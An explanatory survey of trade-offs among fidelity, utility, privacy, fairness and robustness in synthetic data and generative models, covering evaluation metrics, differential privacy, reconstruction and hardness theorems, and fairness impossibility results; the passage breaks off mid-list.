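# Trade-offs between fidelity, utility, privacy, fairness and robustness in training generative AI

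## Five measures of trust in a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that estimates the pattern behind a collection of data and produces new examples that follow it. Chatbots and image generators are generative models, as are less familiar programs that fill tables with invented customers or patients. Output used to replace or supplement real data is called synthetic data.

Five qualities affect how far a user can trust a generative model. Fidelity is how closely the output matches the real data, and utility is how useful it is for a task. Privacy is how little the output reveals about the people in the training data. Fairness is how evenly the model serves different groups, and robustness is how well its results hold up under disturbance. *Auditing and Generating Synthetic Data with Controllable Trust Trade-offs* (Belgodere, Dognin and colleagues, 2023) calls these qualities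 trust dimensions. A gain on one often comes with a loss on another, so one model may not be able to be best on all five.

### What the model learns

A hospital might hold records on 20,000 patients, with one row per patient and columns for age, sex, ethnicity, diagnoses, treatment and whether the patient died within a year. Researchers elsewhere would like to study the table, but the hospital cannot simply send it to them. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports that getting access to data for this kind of secondary analysis sometimes takes months, and that success rates for projects seeking data for meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) have ranged from 0% to 58%.

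The hospital can instead train a generative model, which treats the table as a sample from a probability distribution, a rule that gives every possible combination of values a probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until its distribution is close to the table's. The hospital then draws 20,000 new rows from the model and releases those. No new row belongs to a real patient, but if diabetes and kidney disease tend to occur together in the original rows, they should also do so in the new ones. Public bodies already share health data this way. Pilgram and colleagues' examples include synthetic data from the US National COVID Cohort Collaborative and synthetic English cancer records.

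The same model can add rows where real ones are scarce, such as for a rare disease. In medicine, this motive is less common than private sharing. *A Scoping Review of Privacy and Utility Metrics in Medical Synthetic Data*, by Kaabachi, Despraz and colleagues, covers 73 studies, of which 60 aimed only to share data privately, 6 only to add data, and 7 to do both.

Synthetic data can leak information about the real people in the training data, even though its rows are invented. *Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?* describes the argument that invented rows protect privacy and the repeated demonstrations that they may not. In the worst case, a model produces near copies of its training records, but there are also subtler leaks. Kaabachi and colleagues found 67 studies that claimed a privacy purpose, of which only 31 evaluated privacy.

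### Fidelity

The simplest measure of fidelity is the distance between the real and synthetic distributions. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and synthetic probabilities of each possible value. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no values in common. If 10% of the real patients and 14% of the synthetic ones have diabetes, the distance for that column is 0.04. A table with many columns has too many combinations of values to compare one by one, so *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (2026) averages the distance over single columns and over pairs of columns.

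Comparisons of real and synthetic data need to cover pairs of columns as well as single columns. IndHist, the simplest generator tested in *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025), draws each column separately from the real frequencies, so it can match every single column almost perfectly and still produce men with ovarian cancer. For patient records, *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling* also counts the rows that break at least one validity rule, with a target of zero.

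A large distance can arise because the generator produces unrealistic patients or because it leaves out whole kinds of real ones. Sajjadi and colleagues separated these failures in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018). Roughly, precision is the share of generated examples that are realistic, and recall is the share of the real variety that the generator can reproduce. A model that produces only plausible elderly heart patients has high precision and low recall.

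In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues use spheres to compute precision and recall. They pass 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images through a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images become nearby points. Around every real point they draw a sphere that reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the fraction of generated points inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the fraction of real points inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated points. They tested these measures on versions of StyleGAN, a generator of face images. One version produced good faces of limited variety, and nearly all the faces from another were poor. The two had almost the same Fréchet Inception Distance, a popular single-number distance between sets of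 images, but differed in precision and recall.

In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested the sphere method and its successors on simple artificial cases with known answers, and every measure failed many of them. In one case, the real points lie on the surface of a sphere and the generated points on the surface of a larger or smaller one. The two sets never touch, so precision and recall should both be low. In high dimensions, many measures give the right result only when the generated sphere is smaller, or only when it is larger. Real tables are likely to combine several such difficulties, so any single fidelity score is weak evidence that a generator is good.

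### Utility

A researcher who wants to predict which patients will die within a year cares about fidelity only as far as it helps the prediction. Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017) proposed a direct test, "train on synthetic, test on real", in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*. To run it, a hospital sets aside part of its real table and trains the generator on the rest. It then generates synthetic rows with their outcomes, trains a classifier (a program that predicts the outcome) on those rows alone, and scores the classifier on the real patients it set aside. It compares this score with that of a classifier trained on real data.

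The classifier trained on real handwritten digits reached 99.1% accuracy, and the one trained on synthetic digits reached 97.5%. Hyland and colleagues used the same test for an early warning system, with data on 17,000 intensive-care patients. They also tried the reverse, training on real data and testing on synthetic data, but thought it less informative because a generator that produces only a few easy kinds of example would still do well.

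High fidelity does not guarantee high utility. *Beyond Marginals* (2026) compares three generators on two datasets. Their single-column fidelity scores all fell between 64% and 74%, while utility ranged from 27% to 80%, probably because a classifier depends on how the columns relate to the outcome, which single-column scores don't measure. Tuning the generators or using another kind of classifier might change the figures, but those choices alone are unlikely to explain such a wide range. Utility also depends on the task, so synthetic records that are good for predicting deaths may be poor for estimating the effect of a drug.

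### Privacy

A generator that copies its training rows exactly has perfect precision and recall. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) added a third score, authenticity, to detect such copying. A cruder check measures the distance from each synthetic row to the nearest training row. Analysts usually compare these distances with those for real rows that the generator never saw. The synthetic data passes if the 5th percentile of its distances is at least as large as that of the unseen rows.

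Yao and colleagues generated more than 10,000 datasets from census and bank records, using nine combinations of generator and source data. In seven of the nine, every dataset passed the distance-based privacy test. An attacker could still work out whether certain people's records were in the training data, in some cases with a score above 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty. Distance measures miss such leaks because one unusual record can change how often a rare combination of values appears without any synthetic row being close to that record. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that exact matches are no better a guide, since two different people may share the same values and the absence of matches does not establish privacy. The expert panel that Pilgram and colleagues convened advised against reporting privacy by similarity alone.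 Belgodere and colleagues use exact copies and nearest-neighbour distances, so their privacy scores should be read with caution.

Yao and colleagues used a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. If the hospital trained its model only on patients with HIV, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) describes a simple version. The attacker knows the target's values and holds half of the real data. They run the generator repeatedly, measure the distance from the target to the nearest synthetic record each time, and use these distances to choose a threshold. Given a new release, the attacker guesses that the target was in the training data if the nearest synthetic record is within that threshold.

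An attack's average accuracy can also hide a serious leak that affects few people. Suppose an attacker is certain about 1% of patients and tosses a coin for the rest. Average accuracy is only 50.5%, even though the attacker is right about every patient in that 1%. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore argue for counting the members an attacker identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members, for instance at most 0.1%. Researchers disagree over which records to test. Yao and colleagues concentrated on 100 outlying records per setup to save computing time. Pilgram and colleagues recommend testing every record, since a rare patient is not always the most exposed one. When Yao and colleagues tested every record for one generator on US census data, the attack did clearly better than guessing for 20% of them, so the leak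 was not confined to outliers.

A failed attack shows only that this attack failed. Differential privacy (DP) covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because it is a mathematical property of the procedure that produces the release. Let D be the hospital's table and D′ the same table with one patient added or removed. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

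Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The hospital would therefore have been nearly as likely to release the same thing without any given patient's data. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The small term δ allows for rare failures, and practitioners usually set it below one divided by the number of patients. The guarantee also covers anything later computed from the release alone.

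Researchers disagree about what counts as a small budget. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that practitioners consider ε below 10 reasonable and below 1 strong. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1 but about 22,000 at ε = 10, where the inequality by itself guarantees very little. Some researchers reply that even weak formal guarantees are associated with strong resistance to practical attacks. The panel of Pilgram and colleagues took the stricter view that ε adequately measures exposure only when it is close to zero, and that differentially private releases need the same attack tests as any others. The effective budget also depends on what the guarantee protects. If the table has one row per visit and the budget of 1 covers single visits, a patient with ten visits has an effective budget of about 10.

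The standard way to train a neural network under this guarantee is DP-SGD, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, introduced in its modern form. In ordinary training the program takes a random batch of records, works out for each one the change in parameters that would reduce the error on that record (its gradient), averages these changes and takes a small step. DP-SGD alters two things:

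1. Clipping: it scales down any gradient g longer than a limit C, replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), so no record can contribute more than C.
2. Noise: it adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the sum of the clipped gradients, then divides by the batch size.

Clipping limits each patient's influence to at most C, so noise on the scale of C can hide whether the patient was in the training data. Tracking the privacy loss over all training steps gives the final ε. Clipping and noise can each make the model worse. Clipping shortens long gradients, which tend to come from patients the model fits badly.

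### Fairness

Researchers use "fair" for two properties of synthetic data. Parity means equal outcomes or equal error rates across groups. Belgodere and colleagues measure it on a classifier trained on the synthetic data, for example by the gap between groups in the share of true cases it catches. Equal fidelity means that the synthetic data represent each group equally well. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the utility of the synthetic data minus the utility of the real data being the same for every group, within a chosen tolerance.

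Suppose 30% of the hospital's patients in group A received a certain treatment but only 20% in group B did, because doctors referred group B less often. A generator that reproduces both figures exactly has perfect equal fidelity but leaves a parity gap of ten percentage points. One that raises group B's figure to 30% closes the gap but misstates group B alone, so fidelity is no longer equal. One that gives 25% for both groups also closes the gap and keeps fidelity equal, but it lowers fidelity by misstating each figure by five points. The right choice depends on how the hospital will use the data, because a study of unequal referral needs the gap preserved, while a program that recommends treatment may need it removed.

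A generator can also satisfy either kind of fairness without producing good data. One that is equally bad for everyone satisfies equal fidelity. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* includes a generator that had collapsed and so had no group gap left to remove. A fairness score therefore means little unless it is reported with the utility score.

### Robustness

Robustness to altered inputs means that a classifier stays accurate when the records it is used on change slightly. Belgodere and colleagues train a classifier on synthetic data, then make tiny changes to real test records, chosen to cause the most errors, and measure its accuracy. In the hospital, a failure would be a prediction that flips from "low risk" to "high risk" because a blood value changed in the last decimal place. They report both the accuracy under attack and the drop from normal accuracy.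 The drop alone can mislead, because a classifier that was only guessing before the attack can show little or no drop.

Robustness to corrupted training data means that bad rows in the training set have little effect on what the model learns. Some of the hospital's rows may carry the wrong diagnosis code, or someone may have planted false rows. Theorists usually let an adversary replace a fixed fraction of the rows, say 5%, and ask how far the learned distribution can then be from the true one. A model can have this property without being robust to altered inputs, and vice versa. A generator that learns well despite bad rows may still yield a classifier whose predictions change when its inputs are altered slightly, and protection against such alterations doesn't correct a diagnosis code that was wrong from the start. The audit measures of Belgodere and colleagues cover only altered inputs.

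### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose the hospital has turned its measurements into scores between 0 and 1, higher being better, for four invented models.

| Model | Fidelity | Utility | Privacy | Fairness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

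One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. B dominates C because they tie on utility and B is better on the other four dimensions. No model dominates A, B or D, so these three form the Pareto front. Replacing any of them with another model to gain on one dimension means losing on another. The hospital can rule out C whatever its priorities, but choosing among A, B and D requires judging how much each dimension matters.

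No model in the table is best on every dimension, but this doesn't mean that every gain requires a loss, as people often infer. A hospital that runs C can switch to B, gain on four dimensions and lose nothing. Losses are unavoidable only when switching from a model on the front to another available model. A new model E that beat A on all five dimensions would take A off the front. *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) invokes a theorem under which better privacy brings a bounded loss of utility, and better utility a bounded loss of privacy. This would be wrong about C if it were taken to describe every model in actual use.

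Some design changes improve one measure without worsening another. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues drew Pareto fronts for precision and recall from snapshots of StyleGAN taken during training. Most design changes improved one of the two and worsened the other. But turning off progressive growing, a technique that trains the network on small images before large ones, worsened both, which means that using it had improved both.

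### Four sources of conflict

When two trust dimensions conflict, it helps to ask what would remove the conflict. Andrey and colleagues trace errors in synthetic data to the limits of the chosen type of model, the finite number of records, shortcuts in the search for the best model, and the noise that DP adds. Conflicts between trust dimensions can be divided in a similar way, but some also come from how the dimensions are defined, and these cannot be removed.

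Some conflicts follow from how the measures are defined. If real outcomes differ between groups, synthetic data cannot both match them exactly and show equal outcomes. Kaabachi and colleagues also note that some studies count distance from the real data in favour of privacy and against utility in the same evaluation. Data from more patients or faster computers cannot resolve these conflicts. The hospital can only choose which quantity it cares about or find a better measure of it.

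Some conflicts come from limited data and shrink as the table grows. A standard method for publishing a count of patients with ε = 1 adds random noise that changes the count by about one patient on average, whatever the count. That is an error of 5% for a disease with 20 patients and 0.005% for one with 20,000. In *Beyond Marginals*, the generators had privacy scores of 78% to 82% on a dataset of 534,000 rows and 47% to 53% on one of 26,000. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison suggests an effect of size but doesn't measure it.

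Computation is also a constraint, because a procedure that meets a privacy guarantee and an accuracy target on paper may take too long to run. Ponomareva and colleagues report that many algorithms with proven accuracy cannot run on ordinary benchmark tables. DP-SGD does run, but it has to clip a separate gradient for every record and use much larger batches to offset the noise. A hospital with limited computing power may therefore accept a worse model than its data and ε would allow.

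The last source of conflict is the method, where better ideas can reduce it without more data. For one setting of DP-SGD with 10,000 training steps, for example, the best earlier theorem certified a privacy budget of about 9.34. Abadi and colleagues' more careful accounting certified about 1.26 for the same noise and the same trained model.

A single trade-off can have several of these sources. Differential privacy by definition forces some randomness into any useful release, and the number of patients determines how much damage that randomness does. A poor method also adds more randomness than the guarantee requires. An experiment with one generator on one table cannot separate these sources, because that requires varying the size of the table, the computing time and the generator separately.

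## Proved limits on private and accurate data generation

Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin (2021), in *Covariance's Loss is Privacy's Gain*, use two cases to show that privacy and accuracy are each trivial to achieve alone. A hospital that releases a table of zeros gives its patients perfect privacy, because the release would be the same whatever their records contained, but the table is useless. If the hospital releases its original table instead, it gets perfect fidelity and exposes everyone in it. Achieving a good deal of both is hard, and several theorems set limits on how much of both is possible.

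### Reconstructing records from counts

In 2003, Dinur and Nissim proved that enough totals reveal individual records, even when every total is slightly wrong. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain the proof with a table in which each of n people has one secret bit. In a hospital's table, for example, the bit might be 1 for a patient with HIV and 0 for one without. An attacker knows every other column and asks how many patients with a given property have HIV. The property can use only the known columns, and the attacker cannot ask about a patient by name. Each of the hospital's answers is wrong by at most t patients.

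Suppose no two patients share the same known values, and the attacker asks about every possible subset of patients. The attacker then picks any list of HIV statuses that agrees with every answer to within t. At least one such list exists, because the true list qualifies. The chosen list can be wrong about at most 4t patients. If it were wrong about more, it would make more than 2t mistakes of one kind, such as marking patients with HIV as free of it. For the question about exactly those patients, the true answer would be above 2t and the list would imply an answer of 0, but no reply can be within t of both. So even if every answer is off by 5% of the number of patients, the attacker gets at least 80% of the statuses right.

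This attack takes 2ⁿ questions, which is too many for even a few hundred patients. Dinur and Nissim's faster attack uses a number of random questions proportional to n, plus linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many inequalities. It works because a list with w mistakes will give a count that differs from the true count by about √w patients on at least one of the random questions. Both counts must be within t of the hospital's answer, so w cannot be much more than t². With 20,000 patients and answers accurate to within 10, the attacker would be wrong about a few hundred people, give or take a constant factor. The attack stops working once t reaches about √n, which is 141 patients here.

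A synthetic table answers all such questions at once, because anyone can count its rows. If its counts match the real table's too closely on too many questions, an attacker can use them in the same way. This conflict follows from the definitions of accuracy and privacy, since precise answers to enough questions determine the secret bits, however the answers were produced. The threshold of √n is 0.7% of 20,000 patients but only 0.07% of 2 million, so a hospital that needs accurate percentages can escape the faster attack by adding patients, though the same noise can still be too large for accurate percentages in a small group. Adding patients doesn't help a hospital that needs counts correct to within a few patients.

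An error above √n does not guarantee privacy either. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a hospital that answers every question using data from a random half of its patients. No attacker can reconstruct the other half's data, but the answers may reveal everything about the patients in the sample.

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on the statistics. Li, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *DPSyn*, dispute the common reading that nobody can privately publish many accurate statistics at once. If a fixed error is acceptable, such as 0.001% of the records in each table cell, the number of tables that a hospital can publish grows at least in proportion to n. They also examined a later reconstruction theorem for counts over six columns at a time. With 45 yes/no columns and a million records, it applies only if the errors are below about 10⁻⁶⁴, which is more accuracy than anyone would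 ask for. However, Cohen and colleagues report that the US Census Bureau carried out a large reconstruction in 2018, which led it to adopt differential privacy for its 2020 census products. The objection therefore holds against some versions of the theorem at realistic data sizes, but reconstruction remains a danger in general.

### Private tables that no fast program can find

The hospital might decide to preserve only two-way marginals. A two-way marginal is the fraction of patients with particular values in two particular columns, such as the fraction who smoke and have diabetes. A table with 100 yes/no columns has 4,950 pairs of columns. Given enough patients, the hospital can add noise to each fraction and publish them all privately and accurately. Turning the noisy fractions into a table of invented patients is harder. The obvious method assigns a weight to each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰)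 possible rows.

Ullman and Vadhan (2020), in *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data*, proved a limit for tables with d yes/no columns and any number of rows up to a fixed power of d. No differentially private program that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the table's size) can always produce a synthetic table whose two-way marginals are all within a certain constant of the real ones. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Their existence is unproven, but most of cryptography depends on it.

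The proof uses a table on which any fast program must fail. Each row holds a message with a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Ullman and Vadhan encode each row so that the signature can be verified through many small checks, each reading only a few columns. Every real row passes every check, so a synthetic table that preserves the relevant counts must contain a row that passes most of them, and that row can be decoded into a valid signed message. Either the message is one of the originals and the program has leaked a real record, or it is new and the program has forged a signature, which the assumption rules out for any fast program.

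A fast program that is accurate on this table must therefore output a real row. Such a program can't provide even much weaker kinds of privacy than DP, including any that only stops attackers from recovering whole records.

This conflict comes from limited computing time and disappears with enough of it. Adding patients does not remove it, because the theorem holds for every polynomial number of rows. In *Covariance's Loss is Privacy's Gain*, Boedihardjo and colleagues list four requirements: the output is a table, the program is fast, the release is private, and the marginals are accurate. For two-way marginals, known algorithms can meet any three. With 20 columns there are only about a million possible rows, so even the slow method is practical. Ullman and Vadhan show that private and accurate release is also feasible without a plain table, if users shift each fraction they compute from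 the synthetic rows by a correction specific to that fraction.

*Computational Hardness of Private Coreset* (Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026) extends similar results from marginals to summaries for clustering, which divides records into groups of similar ones. Accurate private summaries exist, but under the same assumption no fast program can find them once the required accuracy is high enough, even for three clusters. Without privacy the task is trivial, because the original data can serve as the summary.

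### Easier cases of the same problem

In *Privacy of Synthetic Data*, Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin (2021) argue that Ullman and Vadhan's theorem is a worst-case result and that data like the encoded signatures it relies on are rare in practice. They assume instead that the real rows are a random sample from some unknown population. Their program draws a limited set of candidate rows from a known distribution, without looking at the real data. It then adds noise to the real marginals, uses linear programming to weight the candidates so that their marginals match the noisy ones as closely as possible, and draws the synthetic rows according to these weights. It runs in polynomial time if the population is not too different from the known distribution.

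They measure that difference by κ, the sum of ν(x)²/μ(x) over all possible rows x, where ν(x) is the row's probability in the population and μ(x) is its probability among the candidates. If the two distributions are the same, κ is 1. The number of candidates needed grows in proportion to κ, which can be very large for medical data. For example, a table might have 100 independent yes/no columns, each with "yes" for 10% of patients. If the program draws candidates by tossing a fair coin for every column, each column multiplies κ by 1.64, so κ is about 3 × 10²¹. The hospital would need a better source of candidates, such as a model built from public records. Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues (2026) therefore describe the result as relying on strong side information about the population in *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation*.

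The guarantee also requires a lot of data. With 100 columns and ε = 1, the bound in *Privacy of Synthetic Data* requires about 19 million patients to keep the fractions for all single columns and pairs of columns within five percentage points with 80% probability. Such bounds are usually loose, so a real run might need far fewer. Adding patients also reduces the data shortage, but not the computational one.

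*Covariance's Loss is Privacy's Gain* avoids the limit in another way, by requiring accuracy on most marginals instead of all of them. The program sorts records into groups and replaces each record with its group's average, which weakens the influence of any one patient. It then adds noise and converts the averages back into yes/no rows. This works in polynomial time for any input table, and the number of patients has to grow only slightly faster than the number of columns. However, the theorem bounds only the average error, so a researcher who cares about one pair of columns cannot tell from it whether that pair is accurate.

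*Private Sampling* (Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin, 2021) achieves privacy without adding noise. It relies only on drawing rows at random, with weights that don't depend much on any one patient. This method also needs a lot of data. By the paper's bounds, preserving the relationships between pairs of columns in a 100-column table would take at least tens of billions of patients, so the method is mainly of theoretical interest.

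A hospital can also choose questions that are easy to combine. In *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation*, Ghazi and colleagues draw a graph that links each question to the columns it uses, and use a number called treewidth to measure how far the graph is from a tree. Their programs reach the best known error rates in time that grows exponentially with the treewidth but only polynomially with the number of columns. If the hospital asks only about age with diagnosis, diagnosis with treatment, and treatment with death, the links form a chain and the treewidth is 1. If it asks about every pair of columns, the treewidth is about as large as the number of columns and the program is slow again, as Ullman and Vadhan's theorem implies.

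Li and colleagues came second in a contest for private synthetic data that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2018 and 2019. The final dataset had 98 columns and 620,000 records, and the top teams scored much better than Li and colleagues had thought possible. Li and colleagues compare the hardness theorem to the one for logical satisfiability, a problem that is hard in general although programs routinely solve large practical cases. Their own entry did not try to preserve all of the thousands of pairs of columns. They split the columns into four weakly related groups and used public documentation to decide which marginals to measure, which took much of their time. Ponomareva and colleagues report that methods like this, which select some statistics, measure them with noise and build a table from them, still dominate for tabular data. These methods work well without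 a proof that every marginal will be accurate. The hardness theorem rules out a guarantee for all tables, but it is little help in predicting whether a given hospital can produce a good synthetic table.

### Generating from an unknown language

Text does not come in a fixed number of columns, so theorists study it with a game called language generation in the limit, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) describe the rules in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*. A language is any infinite set of strings, and represents the valid outputs. The two players, an adversary and a generator, both know a collection of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one, K, and reveals its strings one at a time in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the generator outputs one that the adversary has not yet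 shown. The generator wins if, from some finite step onwards, all its outputs belong to K.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can win for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For example, suppose the strings are the whole numbers. One candidate language contains all of them, and for each number i another candidate contains everything except i. The generator can win by always outputting a number one larger than the largest it has seen. Its outputs eventually exceed the missing number, if there is one, so it never has to identify that number.

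In *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) added privacy to the game. Their form of differential privacy hides a change to the example at any single step across the whole infinite sequence of outputs, which is stricter than protecting each output separately. They proved that a private generator can still win for every countable collection and every ε above zero.

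Privacy increases the number of examples a generator needs. Without privacy, that number depends on the closure dimension d, which is roughly the largest number of examples after which the remaining candidate languages might still have only finitely many strings in common. After d + 1 different examples, the remaining candidates share infinitely many strings, and the generator can safely output any of these that it has not seen. Mehrotra and colleagues proved that for some collections of k languages, a private generator needs d plus a number of examples on the order of k/ε to succeed with probability two-thirds. For such a collection with d = 0, 1,000 languages and ε = 0.1, a private generator needs on the order of 10,000 examples, while a non-private one needs only one. The lower bound applies even if the generator releases only one output, and their algorithm comes close to matching the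 bound.

An ordinary generator can rule out a language as soon as it receives one string that the language lacks. A private generator cannot react so strongly to one example, so it needs more evidence. This conflict comes from limited data, and more examples remove it. However, the theorem's privacy guarantee protects single strings rather than people, and the theorem covers only whether outputs are valid, not how much quality a private language model loses in practice.

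Privacy is a much greater obstacle to identification, in which the player has to name K, than to generation. Suppose there are only two candidate languages, all whole numbers and all whole numbers except 7. An ordinary player names the second language until 7 appears, and then switches. A private player cannot let the answer depend on one example, and Mehrotra and colleagues proved that no value of ε makes private identification possible in this case. Generation is still easy, because every number except 7 is valid in both languages. More data can make private identification possible, but only if the relevant evidence recurs. Random draws from K meet this condition, because 7 keeps appearing if K includes it.

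### Validity against breadth

A generator can win the game while producing very little of K. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a winning generator can also have breadth. They train a model on random examples from K and require that, as the examples accumulate, the set of strings it can output approach the set of all unseen strings in K. Validity and breadth resemble precision and recall, which are measures of fidelity. They proved that for most collections of languages, no model in a large class can have both validity and breadth. The class includes models that predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as chatbots do.

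An example with the whole numbers shows why, in the adversarial version of the game. The adversary holds back 1 and reveals other numbers. If 1 never appears, K is the language without 1, so a valid generator must eventually stop treating 1 as a possible output. Once it does, the adversary reveals 1, holds back the smallest number not yet shown, and repeats the process. Every number eventually appears, so K is the full set. But the generator has excluded valid, unseen numbers infinitely many times, so it never settles on full breadth. A generator that never excludes them fails on validity if one of them is missing from K.

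This conflict follows from how the task defines success, because examples of what is valid never establish that something is invalid. More examples of this kind do not remove the conflict, but Kalavasis and colleagues proved that validity and breadth are compatible for every countable collection if the training data also include strings labelled as outside K. They suggest that marking some of a language model's outputs as bad after its main training may have this effect.

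A weaker form of breadth is also achievable. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a result by Kleinberg and Wei in which breadth means the share of K that the generator outputs over the whole game, with the strings of K in a fixed order. A generator can achieve a share of one half for every countable collection. No generator can guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal the other half first and the generator is not allowed to repeat those strings. Allowing some invalid outputs doesn't always increase breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues constructed an uncountable collection for which a generator can be valid from some point on while covering a share of zero, and no rate of errors raises that share.

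### Keeping groups in proportion

A generator that achieves breadth can still be unbalanced. For example, a generator of animal pictures might eventually cover every species but produce mostly cats. *Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025) therefore adds a requirement about groups. At each step the generator outputs a probability distribution over strings, and the probability of each group must be close to that group's share of the distinct examples seen so far. If a third of those examples are rabbits, the probability of generating a rabbit must be about a third. This is closer to equal fidelity than to parity, since a group that is rare in the data stays rare in the output. The generator must meet this requirement from the first step, whereas its outputs have to be valid only eventually.

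A representative generator can eventually succeed for every countable collection of languages with finitely many groups that do not overlap, but there may be no way to say in advance how many examples it will need. For some collections, an ordinary generator succeeds after a fixed number of examples, whatever K is. Peale and colleagues found one such collection for which no fixed number suffices once the outputs must match the shares of just two groups, because the generator can no longer stay with the group in which valid strings are easy to find.

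Representative generation also faces a computational limit that more examples do not remove. Without the representation requirement, a generator can succeed for every countable collection of languages with finitely many membership queries at each step, each checking whether a given string belongs to a given language. Peale and colleagues proved that no generator restricted to such queries, about both languages and groups, can achieve representation for all finite collections of languages and groups.

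## Proofs about fairness and robustness

A generator that keeps every group in proportion can still reproduce unequal outcomes within those groups. A perfect copy of the real data satisfies equal fidelity but keeps any gaps that violate parity.

### The cost of closing a gap

Suppose a company has a table of job applicants, half from group A and half from group B. It hired 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so the table contains four combinations of group and hiring outcome.

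| | Hired | Not hired |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 20% |
| Group B | 15% | 35% |

A generator that keeps the groups equal in size but gives both the same hiring rate r changes A's rate by |0.60 − r| and B's by |0.30 − r|. Each group is half of the data, so the total variation distance from the real table is 0.5·|0.60 − r| + 0.5·|0.30 − r|. The two changes add up to at least 0.30, so the distance is at least 0.15, and it is exactly 0.15 for any r from 0.30 to 0.60.

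With 20,000 applicants, about 3,000 rows (15%) would have to change. More applicants would not lower that percentage, because the bound applies to the distributions themselves. Letting the group sizes change lowers the smallest possible distance only a little, to about 0.133, with group A reduced to 41% of applicants.

When the groups differ in size, the smallest distance is the gap multiplied by the smaller group's share. If B made up only 5% of applicants, closing the gap would require a distance of just 0.015. But to achieve this, the generator would have to leave A's hiring rate unchanged and double B's, so all of the error would fall on B. Splitting the error evenly, with a common rate of 45%, would bring the distance back to 0.15. A company that wants parity therefore has to choose between keeping the overall distance small and treating both groups' data with equal fidelity.

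The bound measures distance from the recorded hires. If the company's managers discriminated, a better target might be the hires that fair managers would have made, and closing the gap could bring the synthetic data nearer to that target. Measuring fidelity against those hypothetical hires would remove the conflict, but nobody has data on them.

### Fairness criteria that exclude one another

Different versions of parity can also conflict with each other. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes the dispute over it, in which both sides' findings were correct. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk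 rating meant the same for both groups, since similar shares of the people who received it went on to reoffend.

Chouldechova explained this with an equation that holds within any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders rated low-risk. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have both the same FPR and the same FNR, unless every high-risk rating is correct.

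In the Broward County records that ProPublica used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose a program's high-risk ratings are right 65% of the time in both groups, and it rates 65% of reoffenders in each group as high-risk. The equation then implies that it wrongly rates 36% of black non-reoffenders as high-risk, compared with 22% of white non-reoffenders.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that output probabilities. They considered three conditions:

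- Calibration: within each group, a fraction z of the people with score z turn out to be positive cases, such as reoffenders.
- Balance for the positive class: positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: negative cases have the same average score in both groups.

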